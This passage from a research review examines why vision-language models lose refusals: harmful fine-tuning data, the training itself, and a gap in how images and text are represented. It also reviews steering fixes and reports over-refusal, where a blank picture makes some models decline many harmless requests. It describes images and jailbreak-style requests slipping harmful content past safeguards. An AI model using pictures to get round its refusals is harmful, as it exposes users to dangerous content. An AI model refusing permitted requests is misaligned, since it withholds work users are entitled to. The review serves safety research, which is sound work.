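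There are also reasons to expect a small effect. LlavaGuard's categories include weapons, drugs and disasters, so many of the deleted pairs probably had nothing to do with offensive language. The first stage of LLaVA's training also changes only the connector. An abusive caption in this stage can teach the connector to represent certain pictures in a way that makes abuse more likely, but it can't teach the language model new words or make it more likely to use them in conversation. The second-stage examples can do both, but this audit did not cover them.

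An overlapping team did train a model on related data. In *Behind Maya*, Alam, Kanjula and colleagues (2025) translated LLaVA's captions into seven more languages and built a multilingual assistant, Maya. The Maya Project advertises a "toxicity-free" version of the dataset, but the paper says that traces of harmful content may remain. *Behind Maya* reports how well the assistant answers questions but does not measure how often it produces offensive text.

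The missing experiment would take little compute, because LLaVA-1.5 trains quickly. Someone could train the model on the full dataset, on the cleaned one, and on a copy of the full dataset with 7,531 pairs removed at random, then compare the captions that the three versions write for ordinary and explicit pictures.

### Offensive words inside generated images

Image generators can now write legible words on signs, T-shirts and book covers, including offensive ones. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called ToxicBench, which combines 218 prompt templates, such as one for a small panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words. Every prompt contains the offensive word, so ToxicBench measures whether a generator will write it on request, not how often offensive text appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

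Safeguards designed for visual content mostly missed offensive text in images. Across five generators, a detector trained on unsafe scenes caught between 6% and 16% of the images, and the filter supplied with Stable Diffusion caught 27% to 46%. Software that first read the text in the image and then classified it caught 50% to 91%, but tended to fail on misspelled words that a person would still recognise. The 50% figure probably overstates the danger, because it comes from SDXL, an older generator that spells badly, and some of the missed images may have contained no readable insult.

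Kumar and colleagues also tried to make the generators safer. One method, Safe-CLIP, retrains the text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors, to steer unsafe prompts towards safe images. Another, AURA, is the neuron-damping technique on which SGM is based. The researchers' own method trains the text encoder to treat an offensive word like a harmless one with similar spelling. The table shows how accurately Stable Diffusion 3 wrote letters before and after each change, where 100 is perfect.

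| Method | Harmless words | Offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| AURA | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |

A good safeguard would ruin only the offensive words, but all three damaged the harmless ones too. On this measure, the new method damaged harmless words more than offensive ones, although Kumar and colleagues present it as the most selective. They rely on a different measure, the number of letters that must be changed to turn the closest text in the image into the requested word. That number rose from 1.7 to 2.45 for harmless words and from 1.0 to 3.05 for offensive ones. Because the two measures give opposite results, the claim of selectivity is unproven.

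Stable Diffusion 3 originally spelled offensive words about as accurately as harmless ones, which may explain why offensive text in generated images is so hard to fix. A generator that has learned to copy letters from a prompt can probably write a slur it rarely or never saw in training. If so, the fault comes more from a general ability to spell than from toxic examples, and cleaning the training data would do little to fix it.

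### How little is known about current models

Few studies have measured unrequested offensive text in the models of 2026. The *SGM* experiments, published in December 2025, still used systems from 2023. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people rated 1,500 images from five open image generators, including some that users had modified to evade restrictions. The models produced harmful content for 89.2% of prompts about gore, 47.6% of sexual prompts and 43.6% of prompts for harmful stereotypes. These prompts requested harmful scenes, so the figures do not measure how often offensive words appear in images. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) notes that safety benchmarks still rarely cover text inside generated images.

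The older captioning results are a poor substitute for tests of current assistants. Many current assistants start from language models that have had safety tuning, unlike the BLIP-2 version that Wang and colleagues tested, so they should produce spontaneous insults less often. Harmful requests make it easier to measure how much of that protection remains after a model learns to handle pictures, and researchers have used them to compare systems before and after joint training.

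## Whether refusals weaken because of bad data or because of the training itself

Those who attribute weaker refusals to fine-tuning disagree about whether the cause is bad examples in the data or the training itself. Text-only requests are the best test, since the base model can answer them too.

### What cleaning the data restored

Zong and colleagues searched LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data with Llama-Guard, a classifier for harmful text. It flagged 247 of the 665,000 examples (less than 0.04%), including sexual material, insults to religions and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers removed the flagged examples, retrained the model and gave every version the same XSTest questions. They did this with two model sizes, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

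| Model | Unsafe questions answered, 7B | Safe questions refused, 7B | Unsafe questions answered, 13B | Safe questions refused, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (base model) | 9.5% | 26.0% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, cleaned data | 22.5% | 16.9% | 6.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA | 31.0% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, cleaned data | 21.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

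With full fine-tuning, cleaning prevented a similar number of unsafe answers to XSTest's 200 unsafe questions in both models, seven in the larger and eight in the smaller. This reversed most of the larger model's loss (3.5 of 4.5 percentage points) but less than a quarter of the smaller one's (4 of 17), because the smaller model had many more unsafe answers to prevent. On AdvBench, a set of 500 plainly harmful instructions, cleaning reversed only about a fifth of the loss at either size.

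The LoRA results are better evidence that the bad examples did some harm. LoRA adjusts far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, yet the LoRA versions answered more unsafe questions. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so absorbs the few harmful examples. If so, cleaning the data should narrow the gap with full fine-tuning. In the 7B model, cleaning prevented 19 unsafe answers and closed the gap. In the 13B model, a gap of four points remained.

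All these figures come from counting stock refusal phrases. When Llama-Guard judged the content of the answers instead, the 7B model's unsafe-answer rate on XSTest rose from 1.5% to 11.0% after joint training and fell to 8.0% with cleaned data. The 13B model's rate was 1.0% in all three cases, so its apparent drop in refusals may only reflect a change in wording. Zong and colleagues trust the phrase count more, because Llama-Guard rated some bad answers as safe, such as a fake product review.

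*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, found the same kind of loss in more systems. It compared three multimodal systems with their base models, using 1,800 hand-labelled answers. All three gave harmful answers more often than their base models. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, the increase was 6 points on plain requests and 27.5 points on requests with added text meant to defeat refusals. The researchers think the models forgot how to respond to such requests, but they did not vary the training data, so bad examples could equally be the cause.

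### Readier to answer, or worse at telling requests apart

Since LLaVA-1.5 also refused fewer safe questions than Vicuna, it may have become readier to answer anything, without getting worse at recognising danger. A measure from signal detection theory separates the two:

$$d' = z(R_{\text{unsafe}}) - z(R_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ are the shares of unsafe and safe questions that a model refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a *d′* of 0.

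Zong and colleagues' figures give a *d′* of 1.95 for Vicuna-7B and 1.98 for the LLaVA-1.5 model built on it. At 13B, the values are 2.28 and 2.33. MiniGPT-v2, which they also tested, scores 2.19, compared with 2.36 for its base model, LLaMA-2-Chat. The measure assumes bell-shaped distributions, and a few hundred questions are too few to reveal small changes. Still, the LLaVA systems apparently distinguished unsafe questions from safe ones about as well as their base models did, and the main change was a higher threshold for refusing.

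Training examples that almost never include a refusal could cause such a shift even if none were harmful. This supports the view that the training itself weakens refusals. But it also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a shortage of refusals is a fault in the data too, though one that a filter for harmful content would miss.

### The loss on filtered data

Lee and colleagues followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with LLaMA-2-Chat 7B as the base model, but filtered the data first. They dropped an example if Llama-Guard 3, a later version of the classifier, flagged its question or answer, or if an image detector flagged its picture. The average unsafe-answer rate on typed requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, so they blame the training itself.

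The average combines two different tests. On SorryBench, which has mostly straightforward requests, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, which focuses on attempts to get past safeguards, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. Judging by the published averages, WildJailbreak carries nearly 90% of the weight. Fine-tuning therefore seriously weakened refusals of ordinary requests, but by much less than the average increase.

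Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard 3 both to filter the training data and to classify the finished system's answers. Any harmful training examples that the filter missed were therefore ones it had classified as safe, whereas the rise is in answers it classified as unsafe. Missed examples could explain the rise only if they taught the model to give other, more recognisably harmful answers. The main comparison lacks a matching system trained on the unfiltered data, which would show how much the filter helped.

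Refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so here too part of the change was a general drop in refusals. The size of that part is uncertain, because Zong and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-Chat refused only 31.6% of the same questions. The studies' results also differ for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which refused 8.8% of the safe questions in Zong and colleagues' test and 25.3% in Lee and colleagues'. For Vicuna-7B the figures are close, at 26.0% and 27.3%. In Zong and colleagues' tests, then, LLaVA-1.5 refused both harmful and harmless requests far less often than Vicuna did, while in Lee and colleagues' it answered many more harmful requests but refused harmless ones almost as often.

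Differences in prompts or scoring could explain this. Lee and colleagues' paper gives two accounts of how these refusals were scored, keyword matching in one place and GPT-4's judgement in another. Until someone rescores both sets of answers in the same way, the general loss of refusals is a likely but unestablished explanation for much of the damage.

The two studies also differ on whether other abilities suffered. Lee and colleagues' system averaged 51.4% on seven text benchmarks, the same as its base model. In Zong and colleagues' tests, the 7B LLaVA-1.5 scored 12 points lower than Vicuna on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Refusals can evidently weaken while knowledge and reasoning stay intact, but sometimes those decline too.

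### What the layer analysis adds

Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to LLaMA-2-Chat and to the multimodal system built on it, then compared their hidden states layer by layer to see where the change happened. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers and around 0.2 in the deepest. It was about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which are related to refusal, and was already fairly low in those layers early in training.

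This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because each layer works on the output of the one before. A small change near the bottom can make all later hidden states diverge, even if the later layers' own weights have barely moved. Freezing layers during training is a better test:

| Layers frozen | Unsafe-answer rate, typed requests | Accuracy on picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 64.3% |
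| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 65.2% |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 48.3% |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, although the last group contains almost twice as many layers, so those middle layers seem to matter for refusals. But freezing them prevented only about a third of the loss, so changes elsewhere must account for the rest.

The result from Lee and colleagues also doesn't show whether bad data or the training itself caused the damage. They located some of it in particular layers, but harmful examples might well change the same layers.

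### How far harmful examples spread

Harmful training examples can affect how a model answers very different requests, so even the few that a filter misses can matter. Gulati and Raval (2026) show this in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a multimodal model from Google, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it general questions unrelated to faces or race, 150 without pictures and 250 with them.

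Another model rated each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. The researchers took three answers to each question and averaged the scores of the worst ones. With their standard settings, the average was 41.2 for text questions. For questions with pictures, it was 70.7, up from 1.4 before this training. These scores measure how severe the worst answers were rather than the percentage of answers that were harmful.

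A text-only test would clearly have understated the damage. With the smallest LoRA correction they tried (rank 8), the score was 39.1 on questions with pictures but only 1.2 on questions without them. But every harmful training example included a picture, so some of the gap may be because questions with pictures look more like the training data.

The study shows that harmful examples can do broad damage, but not that a handful are enough. Even the mixture with the smallest share of harmful examples contained 10%, more than 250 times the share that Llama-Guard flagged in LLaVA-1.5's data. Gulati and Raval report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 for that mixture, the same score and margin as the rank-8 model trained only on harmful examples. One of the two may be a copying error, so the claim that 10% is enough needs checking.

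Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject reduced the picture score from 70.7 to 40.8. Training on pictures therefore doesn't always make a model less safe. But these examples came from a collection made for safety research, so they may have taught safe behaviour better than average.

### Harmless examples that still do damage

Experiments on text-only models suggest a third possibility, that some harmless examples weaken refusals because of how their answers are written. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on harmless datasets and then asked them plainly harmful questions. Medical examples raised Llama-3's unsafe-answer rate from 4.4% to 15.3%, while a dataset about Singapore's culture left it almost unchanged, at 4.1%.

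The researchers noticed that the Singapore dataset's answers were neatly formatted, with itemised lists. They had another model rewrite the medical answers in this style without changing their meaning. After training on the rewritten answers, Llama-3's rate was only 4.5%. Mistral's rate fell less, from 41.2% to 37.7%. Wording also mattered. When the Singapore answers were rewritten in the style of the medical ones, Llama-3's rate stayed at 3.1% if they kept phrases such as "as an AI", but reached 39.3% if they did not.

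These results count against blaming either harmful data or the training method alone. The data contained nothing harmful, so removing harmful examples could not have helped, yet the same training method did great damage with one version of the answers and none with another. The model that rewrote the answers was a close relative of Llama-3, so its versions may have been safer for Llama-3 because they resembled what that model would have written anyway, and formatting may be only part of the reason. Many answers in LLaVA-1.5's training mixture are only a word or a short phrase, unlike Vicuna's usual style, but nobody has tested whether this helped weaken its refusals.

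*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses in theory how much safety a model must give up to gain a new skill, and it also treats the similarity of datasets as a factor. If the analysis is right, the amount of safety lost depends on the data and the training together, and there may be no single figure for the effect of the training alone.

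Training settings also affect how much refusals weaken, so the damage measured at one setting is a poor guide to the damage at another. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), smaller learning rates, meaning smaller changes to the weights at each step, did less damage to the refusals of Qwen3-8B. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) recommends a cautious learning rate as a simple protection. This may reduce performance, since the higher rate in *DataRx* (2026) gave better results on most of the tasks the models were learning. *DataRx* also suggests that earlier studies underestimated the risk of fine-tuning on harmless data because they used low learning rates and models with strong safety tuning.

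### What newer open models show

LLaVA-1.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat are now three years old, and newer open models refuse most plainly harmful typed requests. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these newer models with 472 such requests. Refusal rates ranged from 79.2% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 99.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and eight of the ten models refused more than 90%. How the models were built made no visible difference, since the six that join an image encoder to an existing language model averaged 92% and the four released as natively multimodal averaged 93%.

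These rates don't show that the old problem has gone away. Even LLaVA-1.5-7B refused about 94% of AdvBench's plain instructions, and its weakness was clearer on XSTest. The new tests also didn't include the base models. Current developers often add safety training after a model has learned to handle pictures, as Google did with Gemma 3, so a high refusal rate could mean that joint training did little damage or that later training repaired the damage.

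Some developers avoid the problem for typed requests by freezing the language model, which protects refusals whichever explanation is right. Freezing used to weaken visual skill considerably. In *NVLM* (2024), a system with 72 billion parameters and a frozen language model did only about as well on visual tasks as one with 34 billion whose language model could change. The developers preferred to let the weights change and mix high-quality text into the training data. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added vision to a frozen language model of 743 billion parameters by training only about 50 million new parameters. The resulting model scored 71.4% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, so freezing may now be practical for very large models.

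### Training runs that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the amount of harmful data and keep everything else the same. If *h* is the harmful share of the fine-tuning examples, the finished system's unsafe-answer rate on typed requests is

$$U(h) = U_{\text{base}} + T + D(h), \qquad D(0) = 0$$

where *T* is the rise that would occur with entirely harmless data and *D* is the additional rise caused by harmful examples. If bad data are to blame, *T* should be close to zero. If the training itself is to blame, most of the rise should remain when *h* is zero.

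Nobody can be sure that a large dataset contains no harmful examples, but researchers can estimate how many a filter misses by planting known ones. If the filter caught 800 of 1,000 planted examples, the 247 it flagged in LLaVA-1.5's data would imply that it missed about 62 more. This estimate assumes that planted examples are as hard to detect as natural ones. Researchers could then train on several known amounts of harmful data to measure how steeply *D* rises and judge whether 62 examples could matter.

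Two more versions of the clean dataset would help explain *T*. The first would replace each picture with a written description and keep the questions and answers the same. If refusals fell just as far, the loss would come from ordinary fine-tuning and have little to do with vision. In the second, the base model would rewrite the answers in its own style. A much smaller loss would suggest that most of the original loss comes from the answers' unfamiliar style, which no safety filter screens for.

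Each version would need several training runs. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the cost, and different judge models can rate the same answer differently. For what appears to be the same kind of system, Lee and colleagues report an unsafe-answer rate of 54.4% in their main results and 58.6% in their layer comparison. That difference is as large as the four-point improvement from cleaning for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

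For current models, developers could supply much of the missing evidence without new training. They have the base model, the version after joint training and the version after the final safety training, and could test all three on the same safe and unsafe questions and publish the results.

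## Whether safeguards are lost or only fail to respond to images

Tests that use only typed requests can't show whether a safeguard that works on text fails on images. According to the image-input account, many multimodal systems have this flaw.

### The geometry of a missed refusal

In that account, an input's score *s* is how far its hidden state lies along the refusal direction, which runs from accepted requests to refused ones. Harmful images score below the threshold above which the model tends to refuse.

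The modality gap is a separate idea that comes from research on encoders. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that models such as CLIP place images and texts in separate regions of the space they are supposed to share. An untrained network maps everything into a narrow cone, so two networks start out in different cones, and contrastive training then keeps them some distance apart. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measure the gap as the difference between two averages:

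$$g = \mu_{\text{image}} - \mu_{\text{text}}$$

Researchers apply the same idea to the hidden states of a multimodal system's language model. If a picture and a text have the same meaning, the picture's hidden state is the text's plus *g* plus a remainder *e* that is particular to that picture. With $\hat d$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the scores are related by

$$s(h_{\text{image}}) = s(h_{\text{text}}) + g\cdot\hat d + e\cdot\hat d$$

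Suppose the boundary for refusal is 6, a harmful text scores 8 and a harmless one scores 2. If the gap lowers every picture's score by 3, the harmful picture scores 5 and the model answers. Adding 3 to every picture's score would solve the problem. But the model may also detect less of the danger in a picture, so that the harmful one scores 4.5 and the harmless one 3.5. Because real scores vary from picture to picture, a correction large enough to make the model refuse most harmful pictures would then make it refuse many harmless ones too.

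Only the part of the gap that lies along the refusal direction affects the score, so the total size of the gap may be a poor guide to safety. Sharma and Saxena found something similar for other tasks. Subtracting each modality's average made CLIP-type encoders 2.5 percentage points more accurate at classifying images but slightly worse at retrieval. Deleting only the main direction of the gap made them worse at both.

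### The same content in words and in pictures

Xu and colleagues collected 20,531 pictures of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and used a LLaVA-NeXT model to caption each one. They then asked models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or its caption. The table shows how often the models declined.

| System | Content | Base model, caption | Finished system, caption | Finished system, picture |
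|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | sexual | 27.45% | 26.78% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | guns | 52.46% | 51.94% | 1.95% |
| InstructBLIP | sexual | 17.98% | 15.46% | 1.28% |
| InstructBLIP | guns | 39.45% | 39.27% | 0.75% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | sexual | 72.96% | 70.64% | 4.23% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | guns | 86.42% | 86.90% | 5.72% |

Trouble recognizing the pictures probably doesn't explain LLaVA-1.6's failure, since it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the captions.

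Joint training hardly affected refusals of captions here, but it did affect refusals of typed requests in Zong and colleagues' and Lee and colleagues' tests. The choice of systems partly explains the difference. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, keeps its language model frozen, so its treatment of text should stay almost the same. The base model of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral already described most of the sexual captions, which left fewer refusals to lose. Neither reason applies to Qwen-VL-Chat, which still declined about 87% of the captions about guns. The type of test may matter more, because a request to describe harmful content is an obvious cue, and fine-tuning may leave refusals intact in obvious cases, as it mostly did for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AdvBench.

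A system can also have both faults. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 15% of 100 harmful typed questions, and to 34% when a blank picture accompanied them. A blank picture contains no danger to overlook, so its presence must have weakened the refusals. Zong and colleagues found that the same model's refusals of typed questions were already weaker than Vicuna's.

To test their explanation, Xu and colleagues located the layers where words of apology start to become more probable. They then added the average hidden state of a picture's caption to the picture's hidden states. The model refused more often, and the increase was largest when they did this in those layers. This result is consistent with a safeguard that is intact but does not respond to images. However, the added vector also contains the meaning of a harmful caption, so it may have supplied information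 that the model had not extracted from the picture. Adding the same vector to a harmless picture would help distinguish these explanations.

Their retraining method, which brings pictures closer to captions during joint training, is a more practical test. A system built this way on Mistral refused 9% to 31% of the pictures, depending on the category. These rates are 53% to 77% of Mistral's refusal rates for the captions. The method also retrieves a related text for every picture and works best when the model receives that text, so words may still have triggered some of these refusals.

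### Pushing a model across the boundary

Zhang and colleagues, who developed MMAligner, measured the boundary directly. They pushed the hidden states of 20 harmless inputs along a refusal direction calculated from text. For each input, they found the smallest push that turned the answer into a refusal, and they used the median as the boundary. They repeated this for inputs with pictures, so only the direction comes from text, although they sometimes describe the boundary as text-derived too.

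They then compared 972 requests in two versions, one with text only and one combining text with a picture. Two other models judged that at least 97% of the unsafe pairs expressed the same intent.

| Model | Refused, typed | Refused, with picture | Past the boundary, typed | Past the boundary, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
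| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

Two closed models showed the same weakness. Refusals fell from 83% to 57% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The share of inputs past the boundary roughly matches the share that each model refused, so the boundary describes the models' behaviour well. The models refused 68% to 92% of harmless inputs containing pictures when these were pushed along the refusal direction, but pushes of equal size in the opposite direction or at right angles rarely caused refusals.

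The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the safeguard is intact. To refuse a harmful picture, a model must first give it a high score, and the high score must then produce a refusal. An artificial push skips the first step, so the experiment tests only the second. LLaVA-1.5 refused 78% of the harmless inputs after the push, yet it refused fewer than half of the unsafe typed requests. A model can evidently pass this test with a poor safeguard, even for text.

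### Amplifying what the picture already triggers

MARS, the method of D'Incà and colleagues, depends on the first step because it amplifies only a signal that the picture produces. They had models caption harmful and harmless pictures. At most layers, simply strengthening each picture's existing score made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, but at one layer of Gemma 3 it also made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless ones.

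Because all pictures score high, MARS first subtracts $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, the average for randomly coloured images:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max\left(0,\,(h-\mu_{\text{neutral}})\cdot\hat d\right)\hat d$$

The factor α sets the step length to the distance to the nearer of two points, the average state of refused texts and the average state of accepted texts. A picture with a negative remaining score stays unchanged. The table shows the share of pictures that each of five models refused to caption before and after the change.

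| Model | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

This is the best evidence for a dormant safeguard, because a direction learned only from text separates harmful pictures from harmless ones. The measure *d′*, used earlier to distinguish poor recognition of danger from a general readiness to answer, supports that reading for some models. It barely changes for Gemma 3 (2.2 before, 2.1 after) or Qwen3.5 (2.3 before, 2.5 after), which could already distinguish the two kinds of picture and mainly needed a lower threshold for refusing. For Molmo2 it rises from 0.2 to 1.9, so its hidden states contained a distinction that its answers had hardly shown.

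The transfer works only under certain conditions. Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures. When D'Incà and colleagues changed every layer instead of one selected layer, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused almost no harmful pictures. Even the full method lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU from 50.8% to 38.2%, a serious loss that the researchers play down. On a test with harmful videos, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5.

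MARS and MMAligner seem to conflict on how high pictures score. D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures score high whether or not they are harmful, while Zhang and colleagues found that harmful inputs with pictures score below the boundary. Both findings can be right if the boundary is also higher for pictures than for text. The two teams also analysed different models and gave them different tasks, so nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

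### When the gap appears, and what shrinking it achieves

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between image and text vectors by comparing their averages and spread at every layer. Across a handful of LLaVA-type systems, the size of the gap after fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers. The gap was already present after the first training stage, which changes only the connector, and its size then correlated at 0.93 with its size after fine-tuning.

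With five systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so the link with safety could be chance. The experiment that followed is more informative. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to the connector's training, in a method called ReGap:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2$$

Here $v_a$ and $t_b$ are the *m* image tokens and *n* text tokens of a training pair, and α keeps the penalty from overwhelming the captioning loss. The penalty pulls every image token towards every text token in the caption and uses no safety examples.

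Shrinking the gap lowered the average unsafe-answer rate of LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna, its base model, had a rate of 12.4% on text alone, so this removed only about 15% of the difference between the two models' rates. The reduction ranged from 16.3 percentage points to zero across benchmarks. Two other systems improved more, by 9 and 24 points, although Yang and colleagues had to train both on incomplete data. Average performance on ordinary visual tasks fell by about one point.

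ReGap supports the view that the gap contributes to unsafe answers, but most of the problem remains. The penalty reduces distance in all directions, so the part along the refusal direction may shrink little. Some of the remaining difference may also be unrelated to pictures, because the comparison is between LLaVA with pictures and Vicuna without them, and so includes any refusals of typed requests that LLaVA lost in fine-tuning.

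Applying the same penalty during fine-tuning instead lowered the rate on the most responsive benchmark only from 68.3% to 67%. If the gap is worth reducing, the best time to do so appears to be the connector's first training stage.

### Pictures that make models more cautious

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that adding a picture can make models refuse more, contrary to the usual assumption in the image-input account that pictures weaken refusals. They gave models the same typed requests with and without a blank white picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects with the picture and 12% without it. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose by 34 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by 23, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. In three of these four models, the picture had almost no effect on plainly neutral requests.

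Vendors' filters can't be the whole cause, because Qwen3-VL-8B showed a rise of about 30 points when the researchers ran it on their own machines. Two other open models showed no clear change, and Pixtral 12B's unsafe-answer rate rose from 48% to 81%.

In terms of the formula above, $g\cdot\hat d$ may raise scores in some models and lower them in others. This is only an interpretation, since the study measured answers and not hidden states. But it would explain why older systems such as LLaVA-1.5 seem to refuse fewer harmful requests when given a picture, while some newer ones refuse too many harmless ones. Safety training that included pictures may have taught the newer models to treat any picture as a warning sign. The effect also depended on irrelevant details. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on harmless requests was 22 percentage points higher with a black picture than with a white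 one.

The added caution cut Claude's unsafe-answer rate on a matching set of harmful requests from 18% to zero. But if one in ten sensitive requests were harmful, the blank picture would cause about 25 unnecessary refusals for every harmful answer it prevented. A method that moves all pictures towards refusal would risk the same trade-off.

### Which pictures a model should refuse

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the newest broad comparison, tested ten models on typed requests and on several combinations of picture and question. Five of the models refused directly harmful requests more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture showed. When a harmful picture came with a harmless question, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

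| Model | Harmful request, no picture | Harmful picture, unrelated harmless question | Harmful picture, request for the steps of the activity shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 17.5% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 5.5% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 3.5% | 10.4% |

Li and colleagues interpret the low rates in the middle column as a sign that safety decisions depend mainly on text. But the harmless questions had nothing to do with the pictures, and refusing them counts as over-refusal in the paper itself. A model that answers a history question despite an unpleasant picture is arguably behaving well. The last column is a better test because the picture makes the request harmful. There, some recent models refuse almost as reliably as they do with typed requests, while others mostly comply.

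The same objection applies to tests that ask for descriptions. Xu and colleagues' categories include alcohol and cigarettes, but few people would want an assistant to refuse to describe a wine bottle. A blind user or a content moderator may need an accurate description even of a violent picture. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single refusal policy for all users makes models refuse both too much and too little, and proposes a method for adjusting what a model declines. A low refusal rate for descriptions therefore shows that a model responds differently to pictures than to words, but not necessarily that its responses are dangerous.

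Li and colleagues also searched for individual neurons that contribute to refusals. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average on harmless requests and checked whether refusal became less likely, then repeated the search to find neurons that had compensated for the first ones. They found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for typed requests, but at most nine for pictures. Silencing the text neurons cut refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also cut refusals in the table's last type of test by 20 points, so the text safeguard contributes to refusals for pictures too. Silencing the few picture neurons had no consistent effect.

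In some models, silencing the text neurons mostly removed stock refusal phrases rather than the decision to refuse. The study also chose its harmful subjects because models reliably refused them as text, so it is well suited to finding safeguards that images fail to trigger but would miss many that fine-tuning had already destroyed.

### Experiments that could decide between loss and dormancy

A developer could train two systems from the same base model, encoder and data, freezing the language model in one and fine-tuning it in the other. Freezing the model leaves its safeguards for text intact, so any extra unsafe answers to pictures in that system must come from the image input. If the second system also gives more unsafe answers to typed requests than the first, fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards.

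Researchers should give both systems each request in two forms, as text and as a picture with text, along with harmless requests that look similar. The harmful requests should be ones a sensible assistant would decline, which rules out most requests for descriptions. Researchers should also ask each system separately what the picture shows and whether it is dangerous. If a system can't answer, it is failing to recognize the content, and adjusting its refusals won't fix that.

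A decisive test would correct only the average difference between how the model represents pictures and text, using neutral pictures, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If the model then refused harmful pictures as often as harmful text, and harmless pictures no more often than before, its safeguard was intact but had not been responding to pictures. If it refused more of both harmful and harmless pictures, it was not distinguishing between them well enough, and developers would need to train it on safety examples that include pictures.

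## Answers drawn from language habits, and what grounding does about them

Pictures also have too little influence on many answers unrelated to safety, because they compete with language priors, the expectations a model learns from text. Captioned images can teach a model the same expectations. For example, nearly every chicken in them has two legs, as in text. Some researchers therefore speak of knowledge priors or training priors instead.

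### How a prior outweighs a picture

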